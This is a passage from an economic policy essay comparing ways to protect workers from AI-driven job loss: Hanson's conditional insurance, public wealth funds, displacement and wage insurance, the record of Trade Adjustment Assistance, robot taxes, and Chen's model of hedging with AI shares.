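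Public ownership could help with this. Dynan and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for generative AI companies to pay a one-time tax in their own shares, which a public wealth fund could hold. A later government could cut a tax rate more easily than it could give away the fund. Companies would also find it harder to avoid paying, because they usually minimize taxes to pay their shareholders more, and the public would be a shareholder.

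But officials would have to decide which companies count as AI companies, unless the fund took shares from all large companies. Politicians might also interfere with the fund's investments, though making it a passive index fund would reduce that risk. The fund would give people much the same assets as Hanson's insurance, except that they would own them whether or not E happened. It would therefore need far more money at the start, but it would also help in the milder scenarios. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a government could delay the expense by agreeing to start buying shares only if capital's share of income passed a set level.

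### Social insurance

Social insurance costs less than giving everyone an income or a stake in companies, because it pays only people who have lost work. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes AI Displacement Insurance, a compulsory program for all workers, including freelancers and gig workers. It would pay people who lost their jobs to AI, with larger or longer benefits for those who needed more retraining or had worse chances of finding work. It would also offer career advice and job search help.

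Employees would contribute through payroll and freelancers through their quarterly taxes, while companies that used more AI would pay more. Former recipients who earned over $400,000 a year within five years would return part of their income. According to the proposal itself, the charge on AI use might discourage small businesses from adopting it, but some such charge seems essential if job losses are large. If nine in ten workers lost their jobs, paying each of them half the average wage from payroll contributions alone would require collecting four and a half times the average wage from each remaining worker.

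In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) proposes separate programs for temporary and permanent job loss. "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A "Digital Dividend" would pay everyone a small amount of cash from a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became permanently scarce, the government could raise the dividend until it was a real basic income. This seems the most sensible of the insurance plans, since nobody knows which kind of job loss to expect, but it still relies on lawmakers to raise the dividend if jobs do become scarce.

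Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. If a worker went from $50,000 to $40,000 and the program covered half the difference, it would pay $5,000 a year for a limited time. The economist Robert Litan has supported it for years. Brookings (2016) said in a release that an earlier Litan proposal would help keep people in the labor force and tie payments to the size of their loss. In autumn 2026, Litan published a costed plan for "transition insurance" against disruption from AI, which he described as affordable. Wage insurance by itself doesn't help people who can't find another job.

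In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting workers choose between their state's unemployment fund and one run by a certified union or other worker organization. The chosen fund would pay benefits, arrange retraining and match people with jobs. Employers, workers and the federal government would all contribute. Hertel-Fernandez argues that this would also help unions recruit, which would give workers more say over how employers introduce AI. Union membership has fallen from about a third of US workers in the mid-20th century to one in ten. In a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which also published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides. But a union fund would have the same trouble as a state fund if most payrolls disappeared.

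### The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The US has already tried insuring workers against one particular cause of job loss, competition from imports. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to offer these workers extra income support, retraining and help with moving. The program later added wage insurance for older workers.

Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications that workers and companies filed in the first six years or so of Trade Adjustment Assistance. After Congress loosened the rules in 1974, officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Economists estimate that competition from China eliminated as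 many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

The evidence is more encouraging for workers who got help. Although a 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, it followed people for only four years, during the Great Recession, and participants may have differed from the unemployed workers in the comparison group. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared similar workers who did and didn't get help. He could do this because some government investigators approved many more applications than others, even within the same industry, and which investigator handled a case was largely a matter of luck. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during training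 but earned $50,000 more over ten years.

Hyman and two colleagues studied wage insurance by comparing workers just above and below the program's minimum age of 50. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% over the first two years and total earnings by $18,000 over four years. The program returned more to the government than it cost.

These results suggest that the program's main fault was that it failed to reach people. Officials had to establish that imports caused each layoff, which kept out many people who needed help and delayed payments to others by months or years. Deciding whether AI caused a layoff would probably be harder. A publisher might lay off its illustrators after sales fall and start using an image generator the same month. AI Displacement Insurance and Marinescu's adjustment insurance would both face this problem if they covered only workers displaced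 by AI. Equitable Growth recommends helping all displaced workers and keeping any extra support for AI-related losses as a supplement. That would cost more, but displaced workers need the money whatever caused the layoff.

### Preventing the job loss

Other policies try to keep people in work so that they need less compensation. A robot tax makes it more expensive to replace workers with machines. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $50,000, an annual tax of more than $10,000 on the machine would make the worker cheaper.

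The strongest argument for such a tax is that US tax law already favors machines. Dynan and colleagues cite official estimates that new equipment will face an effective tax rate of about 6%, while payroll taxes add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone. Abolishing payroll taxes would reduce this imbalance without anyone having to define a robot. But those taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare, and workers might no longer feel they had earned their benefits.

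The think tank Bruegel (2021) treats "robot tax" as a slogan for a range of targeted levies. It notes that a company would be hard to assess if it laid off some workers while increasing its total staff. It also expects modest revenue, enough to fund retraining or help for people near retirement but not a permanent income for everyone.

A robot tax also has to rise as machines get cheaper. If the cost of the machine in the example fell to $10,000 a year, saving the job would take a tax of $50,000. The employer could instead replace the worker, pay them $45,000 a year to stay home and still save $5,000. This is the basic economic case for compensating people instead of protecting their jobs, though it leaves out whatever the worker valued about the job besides the pay.

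Governments could also limit how quickly companies automate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it would support rules and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement" if job losses exceeded what the economy could absorb. It wants the rules to cover every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Countries face the same problem with each other, and national rules cannot solve it.

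If private employers still offered too few jobs, the government could create some. During the Great Depression, two federal work programs each employed roughly 3 million people, out of a US labor force of about 50 million. Dynan and colleagues think caring for children and older people would suit a modern version better than construction, which now needs more skilled labor and equipment. Many families will need care they can't afford, and some kinds of care require little training.

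A more ambitious approach is to change what companies invent. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They distinguish five kinds of tools: those that make workers more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, let less skilled people do expert work, or create new tasks. Only the last kind is clearly good for workers, because new tasks create demand for expertise that did not exist before. A tool that lets a novice do an expert's job may help the novice but cut the expert's pay.

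Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies underinvest in pro-worker AI because of poor incentives, habit and an ideology that favors automation. They suggest nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. The economist Joshua Gans shares their wish for more equal outcomes, but in *WTF is pro-worker AI?* he doubts that anyone knows what the term means. If he is right, officials would have serious trouble deciding which projects to subsidize, because the same tool might create new work in one hospital and eliminate jobs in another.

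Trammell and Patel think keeping labor essential forever is hopeless. If growth keeps raising wages and companies can build machines that fully replace people, replacing them will eventually be profitable. They are probably right about the long run, but a delay would still be valuable. When demand for an occupation falls slowly, older workers can retire and young people can train for something else, so fewer people lose a job they were counting on.

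## Where private insurance and redistribution part

If job protection fails, people will need an income that doesn't come from work. Hanson wants them to buy insurance in advance to provide it, while under redistribution governments would fund it afterwards by taxing whoever is rich by then. Which works better depends on who can afford the insurance, who could still keep their promises after most jobs are lost, where the new wealth ends up, and whether ordinary people can own any of it.

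### People without savings

Many of the people Hanson wants to protect have almost nothing to spend on insurance. In an October 2025 survey reported in the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 55% of US adults had set aside enough money to cover three months of expenses. Another 30% could not have covered three months even by borrowing or selling things. Eighteen percent could not have covered a $100 emergency from savings, and among adults with incomes below $50,000, the share was four in ten.

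The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that most families' income and wealth rose moderately over those three years, although a growing number seemed to be under financial stress. But Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) points out that median net worth in the poorest quarter fell from $3,800 to $1,700. Hanson's insurance would cost $300 a year, more than a sixth of that $1,700, and would cover only one year's wage.

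Hanson's first answer is that workers can build up cover slowly. People save for retirement this way, but "A if E" is awkward to accumulate because it expires. Suppose the risk of E is 1% a year, prices are fair and the fund is worth the same with or without E. A worker spends $300 a year on claims that share a single deadline, ten years after her first payment. That payment buys about $3,100 of cover. Later payments buy more because E has less time left to happen, and after the tenth she has about $89,000 of cover. A year later it has all expired and she starts again at $3,100. She could instead buy one-year claims and have a steady $30,000 of cover, but it wouldn't build up.

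Hanson also suggests that employers or cities could buy the insurance for people. Coverage through employers would probably not reach the workers who need it most. Among non-retired adults with family incomes under $25,000, the Federal Reserve found that 3% had a traditional employer pension and 15% had a tax-favored retirement account. Among those with incomes of $100,000 or more, the figures were 33% and 89%. A new workplace benefit would probably spread similarly, and people without jobs would get nothing from it.

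A city would have to use taxes to cover everyone. One commenter, who saw nothing wrong with a public investment fund that paid a basic income, asked Hanson how subsidized cover for all would differ from one. Taxpayers would pay either way, but a city buying "A if E" would pay for only one outcome, so at $3 a claim it could cover 33 residents for the price of one $100 fund share. Residents would also own their claims, so a later mayor would find them harder to cancel than a benefit. But a national fund could buy the same claims and give them to citizens, so Hanson's plan and public provision can be very similar.

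The philosopher Tom Parr uses the logic of insurance to defend taxation. *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (Parr 2022) starts from Ronald Dworkin's idea of an imaginary, fair insurance market, where everyone has the same amount to spend and insurers offer everyone the same terms. People know the average risk of losing a job to a machine but not their own risk, and they understand what each policy costs and does. Parr argues that everyone should have at least the opportunities they would have had with access to such a market.

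No real market meets these conditions, so the government has to estimate what insurance people would have bought and provide it. One option is to provide what the average buyer would choose, with taxes working like premiums. Parr expects most people to choose unemployment benefits funded by income tax, along with retraining and policies that create jobs, because they value work for companionship and status as well as pay. He thinks a basic income would be popular too. He doubts many people would choose a tax on automation unless automation was extremely fast, because the tax would deprive them of the benefits of better machines.

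Hanson sees taking from others as stealing, but Parr would describe a tax that does this as payment for insurance that people would have wanted before they knew their luck. They disagree partly about the moral question of whether people are entitled to the wealth they start with, which no survey can settle.

Parr's argument has a practical weakness because nobody signs the imaginary contract, so the government has to guess what protection people would have bought. If it guesses wrong, people pay for protection they would have refused, and Parr concedes that relying on averages is less than ideal. Buyers in the fair market would presumably protect themselves against E with income, which Hanson's contract provides, rather than retraining.

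Researchers could test some of this by giving a varied group of people equal budgets to divide between cash, ordinary unemployment cover and cover against E. If poor people bought Hanson's insurance with the experimenters' money but not with their own, a lack of savings would be the obstacle and Parr's case for taxes would be stronger. If hardly anyone bought it, then by Parr's argument the government would have little reason to provide it either.

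### Whose promises would hold

Hanson thinks property would be safer than benefits after mass job loss. A reader of his proposal suggested that democracy should step in if people without capital couldn't eat. If the owners of the machines had taken over the government and made that impossible, the reader saw no reason to expect the insurance to pay out either. Hanson replied that capitalists tend to prefer enforcing property rights, whereas counting on the goodness of voters seemed "pretty risky".

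This reply has some merit because, after the payout, an ex-worker would own the same kind of fund shares as a billionaire, and a court that canceled hers would make the billionaire's less secure. Owners have no similar reason to protect a benefit they pay for every year. US law also treats shares and benefits differently. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers who pay into Social Security do not acquire a property right to their benefits, so Congress can cut them.

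But workers would not own ordinary fund shares until E happened. The trustee would then have to take assets from investors who had paid $97 of every $100 and give them to people who had paid the other $3. The investors would have a strong incentive to dispute the participation figures or lobby for a law suspending the contracts.

The US government has broken a similar promise before. Many bonds once had gold clauses, which let lenders demand payment in gold or its equivalent if the dollar lost value. Congress voided these clauses in 1933, just as the dollar was losing value and lenders needed them, and the Supreme Court let the lenders' losses stand in 1935. Congress wanted to save borrowers from ruin, and sellers of Hanson's insurance could ask for the same relief.

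Hanson may also underrate voters. After E, most voters would gain from redistribution, so self-interest would be enough reason to support it. Social Security has paid monthly benefits since 1940 even though Congress could have cut them, probably because retired people vote. That protection lasts only as long as elections decide who governs. If machines replaced soldiers and police and obeyed only their owners, a majority might be unable to enforce its vote, but insurance contracts might be just as hard for workers to enforce. As one commenter noted, Hanson's plan also assumes that the machines would consent to being owned.

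Hanson's insurance therefore has an advantage if owners control the government but still want courts to treat all shareholders alike. Public benefits are safer if elections still work but wealthy investors can get the insurance contracts suspended. Since nobody knows which situation to expect, workers would be better off with some of each.

Even a contract that paid in full might not protect people from wider social disruption. In *AI #5*, a newsletter issue from late March 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz called Hanson's insurance an interesting product that might help a little, but complained that at best it would protect someone's personal finances with a one-time payment. He said that if society collapsed, insured people would suffer too, and anyone who had become rich would struggle to protect the money. He added that the insurance would help little against the danger of AI killing everyone.

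"One-time payment" is a little unfair, because a fund share keeps earning money, but the rest of the complaint seems right. Hanson answered on April 1 that the more people get insured, the less bad society gets. He had some historical support for this idea, having quoted a Venetian officer's 1549 warning that most revolts begin with hunger in a 2016 post on Overcoming Bias.

However, this reply, Hanson's best to Mowshowitz, also weakens the case for leaving insurance to individuals and is a good argument for public money. If a worker's insurance also makes her neighbors safer, she pays the whole premium but gets only part of the benefit, so she will probably buy too little. Economists usually see this as a reason to subsidize the purchase or make it compulsory, as governments often do with vaccines.

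Historians could compare how shareholders, bondholders and pensioners fared when governments collapsed or were replaced, to see which promises tend to survive ordinary upheavals. The comparison would be weaker evidence about E, because past rulers still needed workers and soldiers.

### Where the gains would land

Hanson distrusts local taxes and wants the funds to be global because nobody can predict which cities will get the gains from AI. The smaller the place that tries to insure itself, the more likely it is to get none of those gains. In 2016 he wrote on Overcoming Bias that most nations would probably respond slowly with whatever resources they had, which in some places would be too little.

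Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from wages. Machines take the jobs, but the companies that own the machines are all abroad. Even if the country still earned the other $40 billion, a 50% tax on it would replace only a third of the lost wages. If the country's people had owned shares in companies around the world, they would have received some of the gains from automation.

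Foreign governments can tax the returns on foreign shares, though. By default, the US withholds 30% of the dividends its companies pay to foreigners, although treaties often reduce the rate. If a country raised its tax on company profits from 20% to 60%, shareholders' after-tax profits would halve. Ex-workers abroad who owned shares would have no vote there, and the country's own citizens could spend the revenue on themselves.

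A government can also block foreign owners from selling their shares or collecting dividends, as Russia did to many foreign investors after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Major index providers removed Russian shares from their indexes at a price of effectively zero. Global funds lost little of their value, because Russia was a tiny part of the world market.

Global funds would lose much more if the country that seized the assets had most of the AI economy. Spreading money across countries works well when each country is small, but Hanson argues that a few places may become enormously important. The more concentrated the gains are, the more a worker's insurance depends on one or two governments. Competition for investment might discourage those governments from seizing assets, but less so if, as Hanson expects, companies needed to be close together in dense cities, because a company would lose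 the advantages of being there if it left.

A global portfolio still protects people in places that miss out on AI's gains better than a local tax does, but governments can own global portfolios too. Norway's oil fund invests only outside Norway and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The uneven spread of AI's gains across places is therefore a good reason to own foreign assets, but it doesn't determine whether individuals or governments should own them.

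A government might be better able than an unemployed translator to defend its holdings, because it can negotiate or retaliate. It is also easier to single out, though, as when Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. A treaty guaranteeing foreign holders of Hanson's claims the same tax treatment as local shareholders would help, and countries' willingness to sign one would be useful evidence of whether they would honor those claims. But a country that ended up with most of the world's income could probably break the treaty without serious consequences.

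### Whether workers can own the winners

Someone who expects AI to take her job could buy shares in AI companies instead of Hanson's contract. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), the economist Andrew Chen uses a theoretical model to examine this hedge and argues that AI shares are expensive partly because investors want protection from AI.

AI agents wrote the paper from Chen's outline, apart from the preface and most of an appendix about how they drafted it. Chen also corrected a few errors by hand. Proposition 3 is that people who can't hedge may rationally want to block AI even when it would probably benefit them. According to the preface, the proposition is incorrect as written but holds if the risk of human extinction is left out. The results below do not depend on it, but they are not forecasts, because they come from parameters that Chen's agents used to illustrate the model.

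The model has a typical household, which invests in public shares, and a group of AI owners, who also hold private companies. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main case, it raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, leaving the household with 25% less. Dividends from public AI companies more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. Investors pay extra for AI shares because those shares do best when the household is poorest.

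With a 1% yearly risk of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. At a 0.1% yearly risk, the ratios are 10.4 and 9.8. The risk of extinction makes the hedge less valuable, since nobody would be alive to collect. If one singularity in five killed everyone, the ratios at a 1% yearly risk would fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

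AI shares are a weaker hedge than they first appear because they are expensive, so each dollar buys less dividend income. At the 1% risk, $100 of AI shares pays about $3.80 a year, while $100 of other shares pays $7.50. AI dividends grow much faster, but after a singularity the AI shares pay only about $12, compared with about $9 for the others.

The household also can't buy founders' stakes, shares in unlisted companies or shares in companies that don't exist yet. Chen argues that access to these would let it insure itself fully, and that most of the extra price of AI shares would then disappear. This is plausible, but the model assumes that the household's share of consumption halves, without working out how much different shareholdings would protect it.

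Many workers would be more exposed than this household, because the poorer half of Americans own almost no shares. Retirement accounts help slightly. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) reports that this half holds 5.2% of the savings in plans such as 401(k)s.

Hanson's contract would give someone with little money much more protection than AI shares. Suppose a fund held all the public shares in Chen's model, and a one-year "A if E" claim paid out in a singularity. The household's losses make an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to it afterwards, so it would pay about $4.60 for a claim on a $100 fund share. The odds and the fund's growth alone would justify only about $1.50. Even at the higher price, $300 goes a long way:

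| $300 spent on | Value after a singularity | Value otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | About $700 | About $300 |
| One-year claims on the whole market | Just under $10,000 | Nothing |

These figures leave out dividends and ordinary growth during the year. A worker with large savings might reasonably prefer AI shares, because she still owns them in the 99 years out of 100 when nothing happens, but a worker with $300 can't protect herself by buying shares.

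With a diversified fund, the worker also doesn't have to guess which companies will win. One of Hanson's readers looked at four leading AI funds in 2023 and found that all had done worse than the market. The reader suspected that companies using AI might gain more than companies making it. But a diversified fund would buy private companies only after they listed, at prices that already reflected their success.

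The contract could avoid part of this problem if founders sold the insurance. A founder who put $1 million of index funds in trust would lose them in a singularity but keep her company, in effect sharing some of her private gains with workers. But the payout could not exceed the value of the assets in trust, and people who had not yet founded the winning companies could not sell insurance against those companies' success.

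A government could tax those people after they became rich. Chen illustrates this with a much larger singularity, in which total consumption rises tenfold and the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was. Say total consumption starts at $100, of which the household gets $70. Afterwards the total is $1,000, but the household gets $35 and the AI owners get $965. A 30% tax on the owners' consumption raises about $290. Even if 27% of that is wasted, the household ends up with about $246, or 3.5 times its original $70.

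The same tax could also make up for the household's losses in the milder case, without tenfold growth. Total consumption would be $150, and the household would have $52.50 before the transfer. With the same waste, it would end up with about $74, slightly more than it started with.

These calculations assume that the government can collect the tax. In the model, owners don't move abroad, invest less because of the tax or persuade lawmakers to repeal it. Chen suggests designing transfers in advance, to begin only if a singularity happens. Workers would have a public promise with a trigger much like that of Hanson's insurance, but they would still depend on a future government to keep it.

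Investors' records could show how much of AI companies' growth happens before the public can buy their shares. If most of it does, Hanson's fund would give workers only a small part of the gains, which would strengthen the case for taxing private owners. A diversified fund would capture much more if most of the gains come after listing or go to ordinary companies that use AI.
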